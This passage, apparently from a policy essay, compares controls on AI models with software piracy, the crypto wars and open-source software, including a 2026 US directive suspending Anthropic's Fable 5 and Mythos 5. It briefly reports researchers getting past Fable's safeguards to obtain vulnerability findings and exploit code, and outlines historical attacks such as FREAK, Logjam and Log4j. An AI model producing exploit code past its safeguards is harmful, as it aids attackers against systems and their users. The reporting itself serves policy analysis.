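Putting a monetary value on pirated copies is even harder than counting them. TorrentFreak's *PC Software Piracy Decreases Worldwide But Remains Rampant* (2018) reports that BSA valued the unlicensed software of 2017 at $46.3 billion. That figure is the number of copies multiplied by an average price, which many of the people who had those copies would never have paid. In 2005 *The Economist* accused BSA of treating every pirated copy as a lost sale. Computerwoche's *BSA defends its research* reports that John Gantz, IDC's chief research officer, defended the data and pointed to the firm's analysts in over 50 countries. But even good data on the number of copies would not show how many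 sales the industry lost.

*Piracy and the Legitimate Demand for Recorded Music* (Hui and Png, 2003) compared CD sales across countries from 1994 to 1998 and found that piracy reduced them, but by considerably less than the industry claimed. According to Boyle, the effect of the downloads that followed was disputed. One prominent study found almost no effect on sales, but critics attacked its methods, and other studies supported the record companies.

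BSA's figures have faults, but the differences between countries are too large to blame on the method. In 2017 the unlicensed share of software was 16% in Japan and New Zealand, 66% in China and 84% in Bangladesh. Copying a program cost next to nothing in all four countries, so the cost of copying presumably explains very little of the difference. Incomes, prices, law enforcement and habit presumably explain much of it.

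### Cheap subscriptions and hosted software

Biddle and colleagues advised companies to compete with pirates on convenience and price. They thought stronger copy protection could backfire, because a song that plays on only three machines is a worse product than a free pirated copy that plays on any machine.

The music and film industries eventually accepted this, first with Apple's iTunes store and then with subscription services such as Spotify and Netflix. Klumpp cites a forecast by the network company Cisco that file sharing would fall from about 40% of internet traffic in 2010 to 20% in 2015. Cisco still expected file-sharing traffic to grow by 23% a year. Its share would fall because people would stream far more, so the forecast doesn't imply that Cisco expected less piracy.

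Enforcement helped in some places. France introduced a "three strikes" law in 2009, under which repeat offenders could lose their internet connection. One study estimated that the law raised legal digital sales by up to 25%, or €13.8 million a year. The agency that ran it cost €12 million a year. YouTube took a cheaper approach, using software that recognises copyrighted material in uploaded videos. The owner can then block the video or leave it up and take a share of the advertising money.

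Software companies could take the more drastic step of selling hosted access instead of handing over the program. Customers then never receive a file they could copy, so the first of the three darknet assumptions no longer holds.

People can still share passwords, and BSA has tried to measure how often they do. Techdirt's *The Economist Shreds BSA Cloud Credentials Piracy Numbers* relays objections to the attempt, including that the survey covered 33 countries but none in Africa. A shared password is a much smaller problem for the provider than a shared program, because it stops working when the provider changes it or closes the account, and the borrower can pass on only the password.

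It is hard to say how much hosting reduced piracy. eWeek's *Software Piracy Costs $59B in Lost Revenue, May Be Even Higher* gives a worldwide piracy rate of 42% from BSA's 2011 report, compared with 37% for 2017. BSA counts hosted programs that could replace installed ones, so a shift to hosting should lower the rate, but its published totals do not separate this effect from other causes.

One of those causes may be fear of viruses. In BSA's 2018 survey, 54% of the managers responsible for company computer systems named lower security risk as a main benefit of using licensed software. BSA has an interest in that answer, but the worry is reasonable because pirated copies may contain malware and often miss the updates that fix security holes.

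### Does cheaper copying call for stricter control?

James Boyle, a law professor, criticizes a different conclusion drawn from the same facts, one he calls the "Internet Threat". When monks copied books by hand, authors needed no copyright. The printing press made copying cheaper and brought the first copyright laws, and photocopiers made it cheaper again. On this view, the law must get stronger as copying gets cheaper, so once copying costs nothing, control must be almost perfect.

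Boyle accepts that free copying can ruin a business, such as a small company that has staked everything on one computer game. But he argues that people who warn of this count only the losses. The internet also cut the cost of producing, advertising and delivering a work, and enlarged the market. A seller may earn more from a huge market with many pirates than from a small one with none. Search engines also made illegal copies easier to find.

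His best evidence is the video recorder. Film studios tried to make Sony liable for its customers' copying, and lost in 1984. Recorders became cheap and common, people wanted something to play on them, and rentals grew to more than half of the film industry's revenue. If the studios had won, they might have ended up poorer.

Boyle knows this is only one case. He thinks there are few others because the industry usually gets the law it asks for, so nobody finds out what would have happened without it. That is a fair explanation for the lack of evidence, but it is not evidence that other cases would have turned out the same way. Still, his criticism holds even if only some new copying technologies make money for the people who oppose them, because then the low cost of copying cannot by itself justify a stricter law.

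Boyle's second objection is that letting copyright owners forbid cheap copying would give them a veto over a great deal of technology, because computers and networks copy things constantly, for good purposes and bad. He concludes that the exceptions to copyright become more important as copying gets cheaper.

The first objection applies only when the harm is lost income, which new income can offset. If someone uses a copied file to hurt another person, the developer's extra sales don't help the victim. So someone can accept Boyle's argument about films and still want strict control over a dangerous AI model. The second objection is harder to answer, because rules against copying weights would have to work on the same general-purpose computers and networks.

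### One copy, many copies and determined users

Popular songs and films rarely escaped only once, so piracy is less direct evidence than people suppose for the claim that one escaped copy is enough, though it is often the main evidence given. Anyone with a CD and a computer could put songs online, and thousands of people did so independently, so it made no difference if one of them lost interest or got caught. DeCSS is better evidence, since a single break of the DVD lock served everyone. One escaped copy of a mass-market file is enough, provided that plenty of people want the file. On BitTorrent, popular files kept spreading once someone had supplied them, but less popular ones could disappear when nobody stayed online to share them. Some users formed private clubs that expelled members who did not share enough.

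The claim that a release cannot be undone also held up well. Courts shut down companies, directories and websites, but copies of the songs survived. LimeWire's maker could disable recent versions of its program but not older ones. The industry could sometimes make files harder to find. This hardly mattered for hit songs, because a new search service soon appeared, but an obscure file might survive only on a few hard drives where nobody else could find it.

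Rules against copying did not stop determined users, but some others stopped sharing when they heard about lawsuits, and many were content to pay for a subscription once it was cheap and worked well. Biddle and colleagues were too hopeful in expecting companies to stay mostly legal and police their own networks. According to eWeek, the most common kind of software piracy in BSA's 2011 report was an organisation buying one licence and installing the program on several computers, without using a darknet. In emerging markets, nearly half of those surveyed believed this practice was legal at work.

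The determined users also had a machine at home that could play the films, an advantage that had little to do with copying. So once a film was on their hard drive, they needed nothing more from the studio, a website or any other company that a court could threaten.

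## What did the crypto wars show about stopping software from spreading?

Record companies and film studios fought piracy mostly with lawsuits. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government used export licences and the threat of prison to try to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. People now call the dispute the crypto wars, though it had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies.

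Opponents of AI controls often cite the crypto wars as a precedent. The comparison became more pressing in June 2026, when the US government used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, governments made and used nearly all serious encryption. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) names three changes that ended this. The US military wanted better protection against Soviet spying, businesses began to need secure communication between computers, and academics with government research grants invented public-key cryptography.

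Older methods used the same key to lock and unlock a message, so two people had to share a secret before they could write to each other securely. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message to them, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. People who have never met can then communicate securely.

This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to Vermeer, the agency tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its cryptography symposium could violate the arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. The agency then tried talking to academics in public, and from 1979 the two sides worked out what kind of security review was legitimate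 and where it should stop. Vermeer thinks the controls worked best in this period, because the people they affected had accepted the reasons for them.

That agreement covered research papers. The government classified encryption products as munitions, on the same list as tanks and missiles, so a company needed a licence to sell an encryption program abroad. Under the arms rules, disclosing controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States also counted as an export.

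The length of a product's key largely determined whether it got a licence. A key of *k* bits is one of 2ᵏ possible numbers, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for products with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers at his research institute to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the Netscape web browser. It took eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

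| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The government was willing to approve stronger encryption products if the authorities could get a spare key, an arrangement called key escrow. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two government agencies held the keys. Hardly anyone bought it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow.

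### A program, a book and two lawsuits

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let people encrypt their email on ordinary personal computers. A friend posted it on the internet, and copies quickly left the country. In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then anyone with an internet connection could get PGP, and convicting Zimmermann would not have removed the existing copies.

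The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had encryption programs printed in the back, but not a floppy disk with those programs on it. PGP's supporters exploited this difference by printing the program's source code. MIT Press published it as a book in 1995. The PGP company later printed the code for a newer version, which ran to more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned them and turned them back into a working program.

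Legal export by book was slow, but a few dozen people could manage it because the program was small. A one-terabyte file of model weights, printed with one character per byte and 4,000 characters per page, would fill about 250 million pages. Publishing it as a book would be impractical, though someone could still smuggle it on a hard drive.

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code. He sued with EFF's backing, arguing that code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. A district judge agreed in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the result in May 1999. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. He lost in the district court, but in April 2000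 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Neither Bernstein's nor Junger's lawsuit ended in a final judgment striking down the controls, although supporters often treat the cases as having defeated them. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its Bernstein opinion to rehear the case, and a judge eventually dismissed the lawsuit after the government had changed the rules. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court to consider the new rules, and accepted that national security could justify some regulation of code. The lawsuits did make the government's legal position much weaker.

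### How the controls ended

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study requested by Congress. It concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Banks, shops and hospitals had begun to depend on secure connections, so weak encryption had become a danger to national security. The council recommended relaxing the export controls gradually but did not call for abolishing them.

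Later that year President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of ordinary goods with possible military uses. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery, a milder form of escrow, and at the end of 1998 the government dropped that condition. In January 2000 it let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. It also let people post publicly available encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government.

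Software companies were complaining about lost sales, the government was losing in court, and foreign competitors were offering products that American companies could not. By 2000 all three were reasons to relax export controls, and it is hard to tell which mattered most.

### Who got strong encryption?

Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got it, and these may have been the people the security agencies worried about most. His evidence comes from the council's 1996 report, so it does not cover the last years of the controls. Nobody can observe how encryption would have spread in the 1990s without the controls, either.

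The claim that export controls slowed mass use of encryption is still plausible, because most people used whatever encryption came with their software. Netscape made a browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans also took the weaker version because it was easier to get. The controls failed if the NSA's aim was to keep terrorists from using PGP, but they may have worked rather well if it wanted most of the world's traffic to stay readable for a few more years.

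But some of the delay came from how hard the software was to use, not from the law. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP. Only four managed it, and three accidentally emailed the secret unencrypted. PGP was free and legal for all of them, so an easier program might have done more to spread encryption than a change in the export rules.

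The controls also weakened security long after they ended. To sell abroad, American companies had built weak "export-grade" modes into the protocol that protects web traffic. Many servers still supported these modes in 2015, when researchers found two ways to exploit them.

In the FREAK attack, an attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wifi, could intercept a browser's request for a secure connection and change it into a request for export-grade encryption. The server would answer with a 512-bit public key. (Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above, because there are faster ways to attack them than trying every possibility.) Faulty browsers accepted this key even though they had asked for a stronger one. The attacker could then break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. When the researchers announced the flaw, over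 a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

Logjam exploited a different method of agreeing on keys, in which both sides calculate with a large prime number. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime, so after about a week of calculations for that prime, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute.

American websites and their customers were exposed to both attacks along with everyone else. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws that researchers reported in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries. If a government demands weak encryption for foreigners, its own citizens may be using it decades later.

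### Copying the program or rebuilding it

PGP spread by copying, but much of the world's strong encryption spread because people wrote their own programs from published mathematics. RSA, the best-known public-key method, shows how little they needed. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT invented it in 1977, and *Scientific American* described it to the public that summer. To encrypt a message *m*, written as a number, the sender computes

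c = mᵉ mod n

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The recipient recovers the message with

m = cᵈ mod n

The numbers *n* and *e* are public, and *d* is secret. In a toy example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out *d*. In practice *n* has hundreds of digits, and nobody has published a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

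A competent programmer can turn this into working code in an afternoon, although making a secure product takes much longer. In 1995 Adam Back, in Britain, wrote RSA in a few lines of the programming language Perl, short enough to print on a T-shirt. The same year Eric Young and Tim Hudson, in Australia, began releasing SSLeay, their own free version of the protocol that Netscape's browser used for secure connections. US export law did not apply to them because they had exported nothing from the United States.

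Even PGP was partly a foreign product. Zimmermann designed the first version's cipher himself, and it was weak. The second version used a 128-bit cipher developed in Switzerland, and programmers in New Zealand and the Netherlands did much of the work on that version.

Keeping the mathematics secret would not have been enough either. British government cryptographers discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, but American academics independently found the same ideas within a few years of the British discovery.

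*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, a 1999 paper by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong ciphers, and the researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

This is good evidence that a determined customer could get strong encryption without an American supplier. It is weaker evidence that restrictions move supply abroad, because foreign companies would have written encryption software anyway as the internet grew. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), by Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar, found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. The main controls had ended 16 years earlier, so the foreign industry did not need them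 to survive. Comparing this total with the earlier survey's won't show whether the controls moved supply abroad, because the two surveys searched in different ways.

Product counts also leave out how many people used each product. A single American browser with 40-bit encryption probably had more users than hundreds of specialist foreign programs combined. Vermeer cites some evidence that American companies lost market share to competitors in countries without such rules, which comes closer to showing that the controls themselves moved business abroad.

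A frontier AI model (one of the most capable at a given time) is much harder for others to rebuild than encryption software was. Two Australians could write SSLeay in their spare time, whereas Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. A hobbyist who has read the published ideas still lacks the chips. The number of possible suppliers is therefore far smaller, and governments can name most of them. But a control fails if even one capable foreign supplier is willing to sell, and several Chinese companies already train large models and publish the weights. Older levels of ability also get cheaper to reach, and the final training run for South Korea's A.X K2 probably cost a small fraction of what Grok 4's did.

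Rebuilt models also differ from rebuilt ciphers in how closely they match the original. A correct Australian version of a 128-bit cipher is exactly as strong as the American one, so a rival either has the capability or does not. A rebuilt model may be almost as good as the original, or a year behind it. If a model can find security holes, delaying rivals by several months could be useful, provided that the people who fix the holes can use the better model in the meantime. A control on models can therefore provide a useful delay even when others will eventually catch up.

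### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer compares AI with encryption and three other technologies: nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He chose them partly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same way as one or another of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, had suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. These are the characteristics that Vermeer considers most relevant:

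| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries are deliberately coarse. The internet had security risks, but its founders saw few dangers to human safety at the start. The genetic engineering column describes the field in about 1975.

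Vermeer does not match AI to any single earlier technology. If AI poses serious risks, takes a lot of resources to develop and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear approach could work. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with internet standards.

The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but easy to build. Here Vermeer warns against copying the encryption controls and prefers the example of genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists worried about combining DNA from different organisms and voluntarily stopped some experiments. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, agreed on safety rules and resumed the work. This worked in a small community that broadly agreed on the dangers. As Vermeer says, AI has no such agreement, and many who signed a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments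 ignored it.

His most general warning is that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of what he calls non-physical assets, such as software or model weights. He points out that even nuclear controls concentrate on uranium, weapons tests and missiles, because nobody can take back a leaked secret and a determined country can do the research for itself.

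This is sound advice for anything already public, but "non-physical" covers very different cases. The encryption controls failed largely because the mathematics was in libraries and a few people could turn it into software cheaply. The weights of an unreleased frontier model are not public, and another company would have to spend a great deal to produce an equivalent. They are closer to a trade secret or a classified weapon design. Vermeer himself says that secrecy and intellectual property law are often necessary for governing such assets, though not sufficient. By his list of characteristics, frontier models also differ from encryption because they have high barriers to entry and depend on specialised chips.

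He also notes that the dangers under discussion for AI are probably larger than those of encryption. Larger dangers give governments a stronger reason to attempt controls, but they don't make the controls more effective.

### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems, and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive.

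Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

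The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

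On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said his department had assessed "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. In a statement reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said the two sides had worked together to analyse and approve Fable. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

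Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

### Was Fable like PGP?

Critics quickly brought up the 1990s. A security company's blog post, LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), cited the government's investigations of people who shared encryption software and called the capability in question "already global". EFF argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech problems as restricting encryption did, and that export controls are easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. EFF helped bring the Bernstein case, so it knows the history well and has a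 stake in how people interpret it.

The comparison with PGP wrongly suggests that the government could not withdraw the model. Reddie explains that people could download and copy earlier software, whereas an advanced hosted model stays in one place while customers around the world use it remotely. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic held the only usable copies of Fable and Mythos, so one letter to the company was enough to cut off every user within hours. Three years of investigating Zimmermann did not take PGP away from its users, because they kept the program on their own computers.

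A closer parallel from the 1990s is Netscape, a large American company that shipped a browser with weak encryption abroad because the government told it to. The encryption controls worked best on companies like this, which had a business to protect. But Netscape's foreign customers kept the browser they had downloaded, and could upgrade it to 128-bit encryption with a patch that an Australian programmer distributed. Fable's customers could not do the same because they had no file to patch.

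The legal comparison is stronger, although not quite in the way EFF suggests. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic was keeping its weights secret and selling the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore examines whether anything was exported at all. Under the regulations, an export inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner, and the Commerce Department had explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable's users never see its weights or code.

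The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because it lets foreign laboratories distil Fable. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to something like that code. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, puts the government's case more favourably: export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model with civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they are for. A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later, so no court ruled on who was right.

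Critics have a stronger argument when they say that others will rebuild the capability. Schneier, the cryptographer who surveyed encryption products, wrote in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that the order would not help because the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, not one model. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes his advice to assume that rival frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year, which is an expert's working assumption rather than a measurement.

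Anthropic says its tests showed that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in the Amazon report, and that every model it tried could write code exploiting the one flaw. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone. The model as a whole may still have been hard to replace, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 in the same statement as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, a government worried that someone would eventually get past all of Fable's safeguards had something to protect for as long as that lead lasted.

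Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the order pushed customers towards foreign suppliers, and say the two model releases that followed it were no coincidence. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released a model built on one from China's Alibaba.

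The advertising may well have been a response to the order, but large models take time to train, so the models must have been in preparation before it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices could explain much of it.

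Eighteen days was too short a time to tell whether customers would leave for good, but their reason for leaving is easy to understand. Companies that had built Fable into their work lost it without warning, including American companies that the order was not aimed at. A business that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the US government decides, if it has the hardware to run it.

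## How far did open-source software and the internet escape control?

Open-source software faced much less opposition than pirated films, which spread against their owners' wishes, or PGP, which spread against a government's. Its developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write, and give everyone permission to copy and change it. It is therefore a good example of what happens when copying is easy and hardly anyone tries to prevent it.

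### Permission to copy

Copyright covers a program as soon as somebody writes it, so people who find source code online have no automatic right to copy it. An open-source licence grants that right to everyone in advance. The popular MIT licence requires little more than keeping the author's copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which the American programmer Richard Stallman wrote in 1989, adds a condition called copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code on the same terms. A company may sell GPL software, but it cannot stop its customers from giving it away. In a 2008 case about model railway software, a US appeals court confirmed that authors can sue for copyright infringement when someone ignores the conditions of an open-source licence.

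Authors find it hard to take back an open-source licence. In 2021 Elastic, which makes a popular search program, dropped its open-source licence because Amazon was selling hosted access to the program. The new terms applied only to new versions, so Amazon turned the last open-source version into a rival, OpenSearch. This supports the claim that a release cannot be undone, but Amazon could also afford to pay programmers to keep developing the software.

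Even code that anyone may copy can depend on a single website. In 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu fell out with npm, the company that runs the main library of JavaScript packages, and deleted his own packages from it. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines long and added spaces to the start of text. Many larger projects fetched it automatically whenever programmers built them, and those builds began to fail. Many computers still had copies of left-pad, but the projects were set up to fetch it only from npm. The company restored it about two hours later.

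### Who uses free software?

Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, released the first version of Linux in 1991 and adopted the GPL for it the following year. Linux has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers since 2017. It also runs most web servers, and Android phones are built around it. Yet only a few per cent of desktop and laptop computers use it. Copies are free, but most laptops come with Windows or macOS, and switching takes time and some skill. Android phones come with Linux already installed by the manufacturer.

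Munich spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to Linux, but in 2017 its council voted to go back to Windows. Staff had complained that they could not easily exchange documents with other offices, while supporters of Linux blamed the way the city had organised its IT department. On either explanation, the price of a copy had little to do with the decision.

Businesses often pay for free software because they want someone to maintain it. Red Hat sold tested versions of Linux with updates and support, although its customers could have downloaded nearly all of the same code for free. IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019.

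Other widely used programs had hardly anyone maintaining them. SSLeay, the Australian encryption software, became OpenSSL, which came to protect much of the world's web traffic. In 2014, when researchers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed that let attackers read a server's memory, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. The large companies that relied on it began to fund it only after the disclosure.

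### Log4j and the copies that nobody updated

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of what they do. In December 2021 the public learned that anyone could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a certain kind of text. The software interpreted part of the text as an instruction, contacted an address the attacker had chosen, and ran the code it found there. An attacker could sometimes do this by typing the text into a login form or a game's chat window. Attackers made nearly a million attempts in the first three days, according to ITPro's *Log4j*.

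Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, published a free fix within days, and users could get it from the same place as the faulty version. Even so, 41% of Log4j downloads between 4 February and 10 March 2022 were of vulnerable versions, according to Dark Reading's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022). The figure came from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main library of Java components.

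The vulnerable share of Log4j downloads later fell, then levelled off. SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* put it at 13% almost three years after the flaw's discovery. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) still put it at about 13%, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads in 2025. The share was 29% in India, 28% in China and 22% in Japan, compared with 9% in the United States and 8% in Brazil and France, although the fix was free in all six countries.

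SC Media describes the 13% as installations, but Sonatype counts downloads. An automated system may download the same old version every time it rebuilds a program, so one neglected project can produce many downloads. The security company Veracode counted applications instead. According to ITPro, two years after the flaw was discovered, Veracode found 38,278 applications in its data that used Log4j, and 2.8% of them, or about 1,070, had a version with the original flaw. Organisations that have their software scanned probably take more care than most, so the true share of vulnerable programs may well be higher.

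Sonatype gives several reasons why people keep downloading the faulty version. Programmers often set a project to use one version of a component and never revisit the choice. Many do not know that they use Log4j, because it came inside another component. Sonatype sells tools for finding such components, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the explanation is plausible. The Apache Software Foundation's *Lessons from Log4Shell* explains that Log4j's maintainers now publish machine-readable lists of its parts and known flaws. These lists should help users find out what they have.

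Updating is also sometimes difficult. Apache fixed a flaw in another Java component, commons-lang, in July 2025, but programs written for the old version need extensive changes before they can use the new one. In the months that followed, 99.88% of downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

Like Log4j's maintainers, a developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot replace the copies people already have. Anthropic, by contrast, could add its new classifier for every user of Fable at once. The problem may be harder for open-weight models than for Log4j, because nearly everyone running Log4j would have wanted the fix if they had known about it, while someone who uses a model for crime has a good reason to keep the version with weaker safeguards.

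### Will open models follow Linux?

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside the weights of Llama 3.1, then Meta's best model. Large companies had once developed their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system, he wrote, but Linux overtook them because it cost less and developers could change it as they liked. He expected AI to develop similarly, and Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year. He argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business.

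Linux did well partly because many people could add to the same program, and nobody had to rewrite the whole program to produce the next version. A company that needed Linux to work with a new chip could write the code for it and send it to Torvalds and his colleagues, and everyone else would get it in the next version. Companies that sold computers or support had a reason to pay for such work.

People who download an open-weight model also adapt it and publish the results, but their improvements are harder to combine than changes to open-source software. If one group improves a model at law and another improves it at chemistry, merging the two sets of weights may not produce a model that is better at both. The large advances have come from new training runs, which a single organisation usually has to pay for. A model family therefore depends on its sponsor more than Linux does.

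In April 2026 Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, and did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break with Llama, whose reception had been middling. In August Zuckerberg said that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. On the same day, Meta published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer.

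On 12 October, Meta announced its most capable models yet and offered them through its own API (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of the older Muse Spark (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before it offers others access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

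The GPL and the MIT licence have no such limit. Meta's condition mainly affects hosting companies, the kind of business Elastic was worried about. It also affects the many ordinary users who rely on a host. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running open-weight models at scale can take a lot of computing power and expertise.

Zuckerberg's prediction was partly right. Llama did not come to lead the industry, and Meta now offers its own best models as a hosted service. But open-weight models from several Chinese companies perform about as well as the top American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). These models exist because each company chose to pay for the training and publish the weights, and any of them could decide differently about its next model.

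### Why weights are unlike source code

When an open-source program's developers lose interest, other programmers can read the code and take over. Source code contains names and comments that programmers wrote for one another, and a reader can often find the lines that cause a fault. Log4j's maintainers, for example, could identify the feature that attackers were using and switch it off. Weights are much less useful to a new maintainer. Nobody can read them as rules, although TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) describes them as "the rules that govern how an AI system behaves". They come with no names or comments, and each weight can affect a huge range of answers.

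A toy model with two weights shows the difficulty. It computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

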